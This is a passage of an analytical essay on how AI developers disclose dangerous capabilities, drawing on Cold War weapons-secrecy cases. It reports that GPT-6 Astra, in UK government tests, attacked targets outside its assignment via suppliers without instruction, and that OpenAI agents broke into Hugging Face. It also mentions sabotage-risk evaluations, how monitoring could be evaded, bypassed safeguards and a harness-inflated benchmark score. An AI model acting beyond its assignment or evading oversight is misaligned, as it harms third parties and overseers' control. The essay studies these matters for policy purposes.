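Mahnken, who ran the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence research institute in Washington, suggested that a state can also gain from revealing a weapon because a rival may then spend a lot of money on a poor defence.

*Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken 2021), an article based on the longer study, gives five criteria for choosing which capabilities to reveal. Two are how much the capability matters to the rival and how the rival's bureaucracy is likely to respond. Two more are the speed and the cost of a countermeasure. States have guarded code-breaking techniques especially closely because rivals can counter them quickly. The last criterion is how easily the state that reveals the capability can move on to something better.

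Stealth aircraft, which are very difficult to detect by radar, did well on all five. The Soviet Union had invested heavily in air defences that relied on radar. In 1985 American intelligence estimated that those defences would remain vulnerable to stealth aircraft for at least another decade. Adolf Tolkachev, a Soviet radar engineer who spied for the United States, had probably helped the Americans judge how slowly the Soviets would respond. The Americans were also developing a second aircraft.

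The Air Force began a programme to build the F-117, a small attack aircraft, in November 1978. In August 1980 Defense Secretary Harold Brown announced that the United States was developing a technology that "alters the military balance significantly", but disclosed little else. The F-117 entered service in October 1983, but the Pentagon kept it hidden until 10 November 1988. Twelve days later the Pentagon displayed the larger B-2 bomber, which had not yet flown.

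Mahnken reports that the Soviet military increased its air defence budget by 8% a year after the F-117 entered service. Because the increase followed the aircraft's deployment, the decision to unveil it in 1988 may have had little effect on that spending. Soviet officials had been able to read about stealth in the American press since 1975.

They do seem to have learned that stealth was real without learning how to defeat it. Green and Long quote a CIA assessment from 1988 that the Soviets could anticipate the threat better and perhaps focus their research, but that there was no evidence of a working Soviet counter-stealth system. (The Pentagon had reportedly fed them misleading details as well, as it did about missile defence in 1984.)

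Domestic politics influenced the timing of both announcements. Brown spoke during an election campaign, partly to deflect criticism of President Carter's decision to cancel the B-1. He also knew that the F-117 would soon need budgets too large to hide. The Reagan administration had accused Carter of playing politics with the announcement, so it waited until just after the 1988 election to unveil the aircraft. A Soviet analyst who took either date as a message to Moscow would have been partly wrong. Readers of AI announcements can make the same mistake if they overlook that a company may have timed its announcement to help it raise money.

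### Revealing a capability in a crisis

Green and Long thought disclosing a secret weapon was most useful in peacetime. In a war, a state will simply use it. In a crisis, a state might reveal the weapon to make its rival back down, but the rival could fix its weaknesses and renew the dispute two years later. Long made an exception for a state that can secure a lasting political gain before then.

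In *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, Jensen and colleagues (2024) saw more use for disclosure in a crisis. At the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), they built a formal model of two states that bargain while unsure of each other's strength, and identified three situations in which revealing a secret weapon makes sense.

A much stronger state can reveal a new capability instead of making a show of force if its rival has underestimated it. When the two sides are about equal and one is taking reckless risks, the other can reveal a new weapon to make it reconsider. A state whose forces have performed badly in another war can reveal something new to restore its reputation. Jensen and colleagues thought Russia would be more likely than the United States to show off new weapons in the coming years because it had fought poorly in Ukraine.

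The disagreement is mostly about how valuable it is to gain time. In the CSIS study, a disclosure succeeds if it gives leaders time to negotiate a way out. Long would ask whether the same crisis will recur after the secret has lost its value. The model can't settle this because its main illustrations are hypothetical crises over Taiwan and in the South China Sea, which show what a disclosure might achieve but not how often one has worked.

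The third situation is also a warning to readers. Suppose Harrow's power-grid model causes a blackout, and two days later Harrow publishes an impressive score for its next model. The score may be accurate, but a company in trouble has more reason than usual to publish one, so readers can learn little from its timing about how the company normally behaves.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic described Mythos Preview's hacking abilities at length but gave only selected companies access to the model, so that defenders could get ahead of attackers. This approach resembles the disclosure that Holmes recommended.

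Green and Long's two questions have different answers for a particular software flaw and for the general ability to find flaws. An attacker can't use a flaw once the vendor has fixed it, but the ability to find flaws stays useful because a vendor that fixes ten may have a hundred left. A developer can therefore reveal that its model is good at finding flaws without making the model much less useful. If it wants credit later for flaws it reports privately to vendors, it can publish a hash commitment, a short code that proves a document existed without revealing its contents.

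If disclosing a capability leads others to repair the weaknesses it exploits, a military would regard that as a loss, but a developer that wants to protect the public hopes for it. The same disclosure can therefore fail as deterrence and still succeed as a safety measure. Safety depends on whether defenders finish the repairs before somebody else builds a comparable model. They had little time, since by September OpenAI had placed one of its own models at the highest cyber level in its safety framework.

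Outsiders had some independent evidence that Mythos Preview was unusually capable. In May 2026, METR added an early version to its chart of time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that it can complete half the time. METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for this version, and considered its tests unreliable beyond that length. This makes Anthropic's announcement harder to dismiss as advertising, though the chart doesn't measure hacking ability and the announcement could be both accurate and good publicity.

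Governments outside the United States had reason to worry about Mythos Preview even if they trusted Anthropic's motives. It is difficult to tell from public statements whether officials in Beijing were worried, since a government that felt vulnerable would have reason to hide it.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI revealed the cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra in stages. In February 2026 it had treated a model as "High" in cyber under its Preparedness Framework for the first time, as a precaution. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the next and highest level, Critical. Reuters reported that OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened security controls. OpenAI confirmed the Critical level on 1 September and began releasing the model two days later.

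Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI would give only a small group of testers Astra's full cyber capabilities, because the model had crossed the Critical threshold. The public version refuses advanced requests for help with hacking.

When OpenAI said in August that it could not rule out the Critical level, the reason could have been that its model was extremely capable or that its tests were too weak to tell. The September confirmation removed the second explanation. The early warning gave 27 days' notice of the release to defenders, but also to anyone who wanted to steal the model. Rivals could also learn something about how fast OpenAI was progressing, since it had gone from its first High model to its first Critical one in just under seven months.

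Britain's AI Security Institute then published results more specific than a level. It tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in a fully simulated environment, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model attacked targets outside its assignment through their software suppliers without being asked to, compared with 6.3% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web reported the results in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). They concern the model's conduct as well as its skill. A foreign government that had read only OpenAI's announcement might have worried about what Americans would do with Astra, but after the British results it also had to consider what Astra might do without instructions.

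The United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents later that month, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, which gave both governments a separate reason to want such a channel, so the agreement may not have been a response to Astra.

Critics found it easier to attack OpenAI's claim at the launch that Astra had saturated ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well models handle unfamiliar environments. ARC Prize, which runs the test, gave Astra 99.9% with software that used features designed by OpenAI and 62.7% with the standard software. The Next Web titled another article *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

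Holmes recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak's observation that Soviet warships carried their missiles and guns on deck, while American ships stored missiles inside the hull. The American ships were better but looked less impressive. A model's headline score is likewise the easiest part of its performance to see, but the British tests are more informative about what Astra can do to a network.

### The mathematics manuscripts

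In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* but gave outsiders no access to the model that wrote them. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors.

Publishing a model's proofs gives unusually strong evidence of a capability while hiding how it works, because a mathematician can check a proof without using the model. The manuscripts were therefore much better evidence than an executive's remark, and they showed rivals that OpenAI's best internal model was ahead of anything they could test.

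The 722 papers don't show how often OpenAI's model succeeds. If it attempted 1,000 problems, that many good papers would be astonishing, but if it attempted 100,000, its success rate would be below 1%. A rival would also want to know how much computing power each paper took and how much people helped. OpenAI could publish or withhold this information without affecting whether the proofs are correct.

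A theorem remains true after competitors read it, so OpenAI lost little by publishing compared with a state that reveals a clandestine capability. Results that can be used as weapons are exceptions. For example, a fast way to factor very large numbers would break much of the encryption in use today. A developer should handle such a result as it would a serious software flaw, regardless of which department produced it.

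### Four kinds of result

These cases suggest that a developer should not apply one rule to every capability. In the table, "value" means how useful a result is to anyone who has it, including an attacker.

| Kind of result | How fast disclosure destroys its value | Who can defend | What it suggests about intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Within weeks for a flaw that a vendor can patch, and slowly for the general skill | Software vendors and the organisations that run their products | Little, because the same skill serves attack and defence |
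| Biological | Hardly at all, and it may help attackers | Governments, health services and companies that make DNA to order | Little, because broad scientific training can produce the ability |
| Automation of AI research | Over months, as rivals copy the approach | Nobody can patch it, though governments can regulate its use | A great deal about pace and internal deployment |
| Mathematics | Not at all, unless it breaks something such as encryption | Usually nobody needs to | Something about where the developer spends its computing power |

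Developers should withhold the details of biological capabilities because countermeasures such as vaccines are slow and expensive. Military theory gives its most misleading advice here, since a strategist who follows Green and Long or Mahnken might conclude from the same fact that a state could safely reveal such a capability. That is correct for the state, because its weapon would keep working. Anthropic's judgement that Claude Opus 5.5 could help with known weapons but not novel ones gives no instructions for making them. Health officials can plan around that judgement, although an attacker also learns that the model is worth trying to misuse.

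A result about the automation of AI research has few direct uses for a criminal, but it can be very valuable to a rival. If METR's estimate of the speed-up inside Anthropic continued to hold, the company would do a year's worth of research in a little over six months. A competitor that believed the figure would have to revise when it expects Anthropic's next models, even without learning how Anthropic had achieved the speed-up. Because the result helps predict when new models will arrive, regulators also need it more than almost any other.

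Of the dangerous results, a cyber score is probably the easiest to justify publishing, provided that defenders can act on the warning. Publishing a mathematical result normally doesn't depend on that condition. In both cases, the developer still has to consider whether rivals could learn more about an unreleased model than the developer wants them to know.

### Where the comparison with weapons fails

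Holmes cites Henry Kissinger's idea that deterrence is the product of capability, the will to use it, and the opponent's belief in both, so there is no deterrence if any of the three is missing. Companies do not command armed forces, and Anthropic cannot lawfully threaten to attack Chinese networks with Mythos Preview, so it cannot deter China by describing what the model could do. The American government could make such a threat, and a foreign reader may suspect that the government has access to the model. In that case, a company's system card contributes to a deterrent that the company doesn't control and may not want.

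AI companies also sell their capabilities to the public, which the Air Force never did with the F-117. A developer can therefore choose what to reveal only before release, or about abilities that its safeguards reliably block. Commercial incentives also favour disclosure. In the International Security podcast, Ernest Herold, who had worked for both NATO and IBM, saw a tension between the profit motive and secrecy, but thought defence contractors guard secrets carefully because they want to keep their government clients. An AI company with millions of ordinary customers has less reason to be discreet. Its incentives are closer to those of the Pentagon's weapons buyers, who, Mahnken notes, like to publicise a programme's success because it helps them win funding.

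Mahnken's reasoning about costs also applies differently to competition between AI developers. He counts a disclosure as a success if it makes a rival spend heavily. The United States gained when the Soviet Union bought more radar, because radar is not an offensive weapon. An American developer's announcement may make everyone safer if it leads a Chinese company to spend another billion dollars on securing its servers, but it speeds up the race if the company spends the money on a larger training run.

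A developer is also much less able to predict which of these will happen. The United States had a spy in a Soviet radar bureau and had seen over decades how slowly the Soviet military changed. An AI company has its competitors' papers, products and job advertisements, and perhaps some gossip from people it has hired. Of Green and Long's questions, the second, how well the rival can respond, is therefore the hardest for a developer to answer.

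## Giving different readers different amounts of detail

A developer that can't predict how a rival would use a result can withhold the details from the rival and still share them with people who need them. The public might learn only how risky a model is, while outside biologists read the whole test and a regulator learns about a flaw in the safeguards. Anyone who sees only the summary then has to trust someone else that it matches the full result.

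### Three tiers for biological tests

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier model developers, has proposed such a division for tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts 18 kinds of information into three tiers.

The public tier includes the question the test was meant to answer, the general area of biology tested, the kind of test, the participants' background, the models tested and a harmless sample task. It also includes the main findings, how the testers calculated them, and the study's limitations. If the test is a public benchmark, the developer should publish the methods and results in full.

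A second tier is for trusted networks, which can include government agencies, selected researchers, important suppliers and other AI developers. They would see detailed methods and interpretation, along with fully specified threat models, which explain how someone could turn the model's help into an attack. They would also get an outline of how the testers had enhanced the model, for example with extra training or software tools. Many experts wanted developers to publish that outline, but the Frontier Model Forum found no consensus. A developer might instead publish the number of hours its testers spent enhancing the model.

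The private tier covers specific vulnerabilities, training data and private test sets. Only those who need this information to manage the risk should have it, such as the developer and sometimes a government agency. The developer could share a vulnerability more widely after fixing it, or after a set time such as 12 months. A time limit makes less sense for a model whose weights are public, because waiting doesn't fix the copies people already have.

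Eight of the 18 items can move between tiers depending on the result. A developer should normally name the model it tested, for example, but not if the test found a flaw that could significantly increase the risk of a biological attack. Some experts also think a developer should publish more when it claims that a model *lacks* a dangerous ability. Such a report gives attackers less to use, and outsiders need the detail to check the claim.

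### One result, four readers

Suppose Harrow recruits 60 volunteers with no laboratory training and asks them to plan a harmless procedure that requires some of the same skills as growing a virus. Half use Harrow's model with its safeguards off, and half use only the internet. Eighteen of the 30 people with the model succeed, compared with nine of the other 30. Harrow's testers also find a way of wording a request that gets past the safeguards on the version customers use.

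| Reader | What Harrow would share |
|---|---|
| The public | The design of the trial, the volunteers' background, the success rates of 60% and 30%, the limitations and an overall risk level |
| Trusted experts | All of that, plus the full instructions, the results for each step and an account of how the procedure relates to a real attack |
| A government agency that has to act | All of that, plus the wording that defeats the safeguards |
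| Harrow alone | The data it used to train the model in biology |

The public needs to know how many people took part, and that number doesn't help an attacker. With groups this small, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 54 percentage points, so leaving out the sample size would make the result look more certain than it is.

Outside experts, unlike the public, can judge whether the harmless procedure is a fair substitute for the dangerous one. The agency might use the wording to check whether other companies' models have the same weakness. After Harrow fixes its safeguards, it could show the wording to the experts too.

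### Models at work inside the company

Biological tests usually concern what customers or criminals could do with a model. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, drew up a similar scheme for models that developers use themselves. It covers any model that does privileged work, such as doing AI research, producing training data or maintaining core systems, even if customers can use it too.

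| Category | Examples of what a developer would disclose | Main risks | Proposed remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research, and the share of computing power that internal models use | Rivals learn the developer's strategy and may speed up | Normalised figures, a short delay, or a confidential report |
| Usage | What the models do, and how long they run without human direction | Rivals learn how the developer works, and the public may object | A general summary for the public and details for trusted reviewers |
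| Safety mitigations | How the developer monitors the models and has tested that monitoring | Attackers, or a misaligned model, learn how to evade it | Public accounts of alignment training, with details of safeguards sent securely to reviewers |
| Governance | Prohibited uses, who has access, and how staff can raise concerns | Weak procedures embarrass the developer, which may stop looking for problems | A public summary and confidential reviews |

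A normalised figure shows how much a quantity has changed without revealing its size. Suppose Harrow's internal models used 1 million chip-hours in January and 2.4 million in April. Harrow could publish these as 100 and 240, much as OpenAI plotted GPT-4's computing power as 1. But a rival that learned the true figure for one month could work out all the others. A rival might also speed up if it saw that Harrow's internal use had more than doubled. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that danger. If publishing such figures could intensify the race, they would send them to regulators or to reviewers bound by a nondisclosure agreement.

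Delayed publication works well for facts that are useful to rivals only for a while. For example, a developer could tell auditors immediately that a new model belongs to a particular family and tell the public a little later. If the model is on sale by then, rivals gain little from learning that the developer had been training it.

Developers already publish some information about internal use. OpenAI has said its researchers used its Codex model to monitor and debug the training of Codex releases. Anthropic has reported that Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive on average. These disclosures suggest the proposal is practical, although companies have so far chosen which facts to share.

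None of the remedies stops a regulator from reading a confidential report and disliking what it finds, as the paper concedes. But that possibility is a large part of the reason for sending the report to a regulator.

For companies that won't answer every question, Charnock and colleagues would give priority to four:

- Which worrying behaviours does the company watch for, and how would it respond?
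- How do its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models?
- What safeguards does it use for internal models?
- What share of changes to its training systems does a human expert review, and how?

They want an update every 90 days, or sooner if the company changes its internal use significantly.

### Confidential reports to governments

Laws and codes already require some of this. Charnock and colleagues describe the duties under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

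Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk, including the risk from internal use. It must also send the state a quarterly summary of its assessments of the risk from internal use. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires confidential quarterly summaries. Companies that sign the EU Code must write a report for each model that covers the model's use in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. They have between 2 and 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on its severity.

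Officials who receive a confidential report are best placed to compare it with the company's public statements. They can spot contradictions between the two, but without access to the models they will struggle to discover that both are wrong. SB 53 forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it does not directly require an outside evaluation. Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because their reports create a record that others can later use against them. But that record deters a company only if the company expects somebody to obtain the contrary evidence.

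Government testing institutes can gather their own evidence. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested non-public versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards and found several ways around them. The companies used the findings to strengthen the safeguards. An institute can also check a developer's claims directly, though only for the tests it has run. If it publishes its results, as the British institute did for GPT-6 Astra, the public gets a summary that the developer didn't write.

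Outsiders can barely check the White House's framework for testing AI models. After an executive order in June 2026, the administration asked developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. It finalised the framework by the beginning of August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Participation is voluntary, and neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or say who took part.

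Sam Altman said that OpenAI had submitted Astra, and he called the process "productive". The public couldn't tell from this which standards the government had applied or whether Astra had met them. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, asked the White House to release the framework. Publishing the standards would reveal much less to an adversary than publishing the results, so there is less reason to keep the standards secret.

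### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has compared Anthropic's public risk reports with evidence that the public can't see. In 2025 it read redacted and unredacted versions of a pilot report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR judged the redactions on their scope, the reasons Anthropic gave, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether the redactions affected any of METR's disagreements with the report.

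METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) found the redactions reasonable and confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred, so readers could be fairly confident that Anthropic had removed nothing else from the text.

One redaction did matter to METR's conclusions. Anthropic removed details of how much *effective compute* it had used to train Opus 4, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. METR agreed that the estimate should stay private but recommended that Anthropic summarise what it had removed. The final report stated that METR had seen an estimate of the increase, so readers knew what kind of evidence METR had relied on but not the number.

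Anthropic made five redactions to its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) accepted all five, but suggested that Anthropic could publish part of one passage with little downside. METR also wanted the public safety label to mention operational security.

Private correspondence was at least as informative as the redacted passages. Anthropic privately told METR that its tests of whether Opus 4.6 could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than the published score suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

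METR's most useful check was of a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. Anthropic had relied mainly on this survey to conclude that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate the work of its entry-level researchers, even with modest improvements over the next three months. Anthropic's risk report said that "none of the participants believed" the model met the threshold.

Five people had initially given other answers, and Anthropic followed up with each of them. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that one of the five never directly answered the question. An accurate summary would have said that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer. METR had also seen the questionnaire, on which "below 50%" was the lowest option, so someone who thought the chance was 40% would have ticked the same box as someone who thought it was 1%.

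METR agreed that the overall risk was very low, and the miscount didn't change its view. But METR (2026) said it would probably have disagreed if it had only the report's evidence. It was reassured by its own tests and by the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated research in any important field. METR published one review of the report as it stood and another that assumed Anthropic would correct the miscount.

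A reviewer who compares a summary with the evidence behind it can still miss a risk that the evidence doesn't cover. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes the company as admitting that the earlier report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". METR had reviewed only the section on automated research, and said it lacked the expertise to assess biological risks. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an outside review of the August report but hadn't.

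Other companies have begun to give METR similar access. Charnock and colleagues report that Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in letting METR examine their most capable internal models for a joint assessment, which METR published in May 2026.

### Hash commitments

A developer can also use a hash commitment to show that it isn't inventing evidence after the fact. The process has four steps:

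1. The developer writes the document and keeps it secret.
2. It runs the file through a hash function, a public formula that turns any file into a code of fixed length. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different code.
3. It publishes the code, which reveals practically nothing about the document.
4. When secrecy is no longer necessary, it publishes the document. Anyone can run the same formula and check that the codes match.

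In April 2026, Anthropic published hashes in place of details for some of the software flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Vendors had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws, so describing the rest would have helped attackers. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 15 SHA-3 hashes of reports and working attacks, including attacks on web browsers and a way past a smartphone's lock screen. Anthropic promised to publish each document within 135 days of telling the affected party about the flaw.

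A matching hash proves that the developer had the document when it published the hash, but not that anything in the document is true. Carlini and colleagues point out that the files could even be empty, since an empty file has a hash too. Readers can judge the contents only after Anthropic releases them. Until then, the vendors are better placed to check the claims, because they receive the full reports and can see whether the flaws are real.

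An independent archive should keep a copy of the page so that readers can check the date, because a company can edit its own website.

The 15 hashes also can't confirm Anthropic's claim to have found thousands of serious flaws. As evidence for the total, Anthropic reported that experts it had hired reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them.

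A dishonest developer could exploit this gap. Suppose Harrow publishes the hashes of ten different forecasts of its next model's score and later reveals only the correct forecast. Harrow will seem to have predicted the score well unless readers remember the other nine. Readers should count the hashes and ask the developer to reveal the text behind all of them, as Anthropic promised to do for the ones it listed.

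A short document needs extra protection. If Harrow commits to the sentence "Our model scored 70 out of 100", a rival can hash that sentence with every score from 0 to 100 and see which code matches. Harrow can prevent this by adding a long random string to the sentence before hashing it and keeping the string secret until it reveals the score.

Hashes could also help regulators. If Harrow publishes the hash of its full risk report on the day it sends the report to California, officials in New York and Brussels can check that they received the same file. They would still have to read it to find out whether Harrow's public summary is fair.

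### Checking a score inside a secure enclave

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that keeps data hidden even from the machine's owner. It could let an evaluator verify a score without seeing the model, while keeping the test questions hidden from the developer.

Harrow would load its encrypted model and the evaluator would load its encrypted test. A program that both had inspected would run the test and release only the score and a signed statement identifying the program. It could also release a hash of the model's weights. If Harrow later claimed to have tested a different model, the evaluator could ask for that model's hash and compare the two hashes.

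Both sides would have to trust the company that made the chip, and researchers have broken into enclaves before. An enclave is also more useful for confirming a number than for judging a risk, because it can't show that the test was good or that Harrow had tried hard to get the model's best performance.

### Leaks, captured reviewers and revealing redactions

Each additional reader increases the chance of a leak. If each of ten reviewers has an independent 1% chance of leaking a document in a year, the chance that at least one leaks it is about 10%. With 50 reviewers, it is about 39%. In the Frontier Model Forum's scheme, trusted networks can also include other AI developers, who may use what they learn without leaking it.

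Restricted access to a model can fail in the same way. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, but a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an access key and used it for work nobody had assigned them. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip, and The Next Web reports that the access route stayed open for several weeks.

A reviewer can also become too close to the company it reviews, because wanting to be invited back gives it a reason to be gentle. METR reviewed Anthropic's automated research section under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review. METR nevertheless published serious criticisms, and it says Anthropic removed nothing from its reviews. Anthropic had also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so readers would have noticed if none had appeared. METR wants future agreements to let the company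 remove sensitive information but not block the whole review.

The same worry applies to governments. The CBS News account links the Trump administration's support for advanced AI to a belief that the United States must stay ahead of China. An administration with that aim might be lenient towards American developers, and the public can't see whether it is while its tests remain confidential.

Finally, readers can learn from what a developer removes. Anthropic's August 2026 report mentioned an unreleased model without naming it, and Zvi speculated that this "Model 2" might be specialised for internal work, too dangerous to release, or held back to avoid speeding up rivals. Labelling a redaction "public safety" helps honest readers judge whether it is justified, but it also shows attackers which passages are worth stealing.

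The Frontier Model Forum's advice about naming models creates a similar problem. Suppose one in five of the models Harrow tests has a dangerous flaw, and Harrow withholds a model's name only when it finds one. Anyone who sees a report without a name knows the model is flawed, and if Harrow has only three models on sale and has named the other two, they know which one it is. If Harrow also withheld the names of half its sound models, a missing name would imply only a 33% chance of a flaw, but customers and researchers would lose useful information about many sound models. Harrow could avoid some of this by deciding before each test which details it will publish whatever the result, and making exceptions only for details that would directly help an attacker.

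## Deliberate misdirection and its costs

When a developer labels a redaction, readers at least know that something is missing. A developer could instead replace the withheld information with a false statement, or keep a flattering passage and remove the one that corrects it. This would mislead adversaries, but also everyone else who relied on the document.

### Silence, selection and falsehood

Suppose the AI developer Harrow has a model that repairs 70 of 100 faults in modern power-grid software, but only 15 of 100 in the older software that most grids still use. Harrow could withhold both results, publish only the first and let readers assume it holds for most grids, or falsely claim that the model repairs 70% of faults in all power-grid software.

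*Misdirection* means causing a reader to believe something false. The false claim counts, and so does publishing only the 70 if Harrow did it to mislead. Silence usually doesn't count, but it comes close if Harrow has promised to report every test, because readers will then assume that a missing score means there was no test.

Leaving something out doesn't by itself make a statement misleading. A useful test is whether readers who later saw what was left out would have to revise what the statement led them to believe. If a developer publishes the success rates from a biology trial and withholds the instructions, seeing the instructions later wouldn't change what a reader believed about the success rates, but a reader who later saw Harrow's 15 would have to revise a great deal. The test doesn't show whether the developer meant to mislead.

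### What misdirection could achieve

No writer on AI seems to have published a sustained defence of misdirection by developers, so the case for it has to come from military strategy. Mahnken, whose criteria for revealing weapons appeared earlier, suggests that the United States could hint at breakthroughs that may not exist, especially in poorly understood areas of science, to make an enemy doubt its own plans. He suggests the United States could also show off abandoned projects so that a rival wastes money responding to a "dead end".

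In 1959 a US Army sergeant, Joseph Cassidy, began pretending to spy for the Soviet Union while working for the FBI, in an operation that lasted 23 years. He handed over more than 4,000 documents about a nerve gas that the Americans believed nobody could turn into a weapon, in the hope that Soviet scientists would waste time on it. The journalist David Wise, who wrote a history of the operation, raised the possibility that it had instead encouraged Soviet work on more dangerous nerve agents. An AI developer that steered a rival towards a supposedly useless training method would run a similar risk, because the rival might get it to work.

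The potential gain is still considerable. Suppose a false hint sends a third of a rival's researchers down the wrong path for a year. If progress is proportional to the number of researchers, the rival loses four months, which Harrow could use for safety tests it would otherwise have skipped. Harrow might also understate its best model's capabilities so that rivals don't speed up to catch it. Both arguments are strongest if Harrow is careful and its rival is reckless, but most developers would probably describe themselves and their rivals that way.

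Decoys aimed at thieves are easier to justify. Suppose Harrow stores its real training recipe alongside four convincing fakes, and trying each one costs $50 million. A thief who steals all five will need three attempts on average, so the fakes add $100 million to the thief's costs. Even the possibility of fakes is useful, because it makes a thief check everything, as Soviet engineers did with the stolen bomb secrets.

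Mahnken thinks that to mislead a rival, a state would need to find out what the rival already knew and have a channel the rival trusted. He also wants Americans to be sceptical of foreign weapons that look "too good to be true", and a competent rival would be equally sceptical of American ones. He recalls that President Kennedy called Nikita Khrushchev's bluff by telling him that the United States knew it was ahead in ballistic missiles. By then, Soviet boasts had helped convince many Americans that they were behind, which added to the pressure to build more missiles. An AI developer that falsely claims a large lead could likewise provoke the spending it hoped to discourage.

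### The Homing Overlay Experiment

In the early 1980s the US Army was trying to build an interceptor that could destroy a nuclear warhead in flight by hitting it. Earlier interceptors carried nuclear explosives because they could not get close enough to destroy a warhead without them. The Eagle's *The Homing Overlay Experiment* (2007), an account by an Army history office, describes the new system. The Army launched a mock warhead from California towards Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific, 4,500 miles away. About 20 minutes later it launched an interceptor, which found the target with a heat sensor, steered towards it and opened a net of metal spokes 13 feet across.

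The interceptor's first three tests failed. In the fourth, on 10 June 1984, it hit its target more than 100 nautical miles above the Earth. President Reagan had proposed a missile shield, the Strategic Defense Initiative or "Star Wars", the year before, and his administration presented the hit as the first proof that the shield could work.

In August 1993 the New York Times quoted four unnamed former officials who said that the Pentagon had rigged the fourth test. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress, Soviets Fooled on 'Star Wars,' Paper Says* relayed their account of a programme to feed the Soviets "half-truths and lies". They said that these had also reached Congress and helped to win more money for missile defence. *Reagan's great lie in the sky* (Usborne, 1993) adds that both missiles were allegedly fitted with radio beacons that guaranteed they would meet.

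The defence secretary, Les Aspin, ordered an inquiry. *Ballistic Missile Defense*, a July 1994 report by Congress's investigative agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), confirmed part of the story and contradicted the rest.

| Question | What the unnamed officials alleged | What GAO found |
|---|---|---|
| Did the Pentagon plan to deceive the Soviet Union? | Yes | Yes, by making near misses look like hits in the first two tests |
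| Did it fake a hit? | Yes, in the fourth test | No. It dropped the plan before the third test, and the fourth interceptor really hit its target |
| Did a beacon guide the interceptor? | Yes | No. The interceptor's own heat sensor guided it |
| Did Congress know? | No | The Pentagon never told Congress about the plan |

The plan was to set off explosives aboard the target even if the interceptor missed. The Pentagon hoped to change how the Soviets saw American missile defence, influence arms talks and get Moscow to spend more on countermeasures. The explosives never produced a fake hit because the interceptors missed by too much to fool anyone, as the European Stars and Stripes' *Star wars tests allegedly rigged to deceive soviets* (1994) reported. The article gives this explanation for all three failures, but GAO's summary ties the plan only to the first two. Some of the deception equipment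 stayed on the target in later tests without affecting the interceptor.

The Pentagon made the target in the fourth test easier for the heat sensor to find, and didn't tell Congress about that either. GAO considered the change to the target reasonable because engineers were unsure how well the sensor would work.

There is very little evidence that the programme changed Soviet behaviour. None of the five questions GAO set out to answer about the tests concerned the Soviet reaction. The unnamed officials claimed that the deception had helped persuade the Soviets to spend tens of billions of dollars, but they were wrong that the hit in the fourth test, in 1984, was faked. If that test influenced the Soviets, they were reacting to a real success. Reagan's former national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said a senior Russian politician had told him, "You accelerated our catastrophe by about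 five years," but that remark was about American security policy and Star Wars as a whole.

The costs at home are easier to see. *SDI* (1993), an article in Arms Control Today, treated the rigging of the 1984 test as established fact before GAO had reported. Senator David Pryor, who had requested GAO's investigation, warned Aspin that public and congressional confidence in the Pentagon's test results "would be non-existent". After GAO cleared the fourth test, he still considered the changes to the target part of a pattern of deception. The Pentagon's plan to fake an earlier success, though abandoned, gave people a reason to doubt its real achievement in the fourth test.

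Allies had also based decisions on what Washington told them. A British source told Usborne that London had been "privately annoyed but publicly supportive" of Star Wars, partly because it feared that a Soviet response would threaten Britain's Trident missiles.

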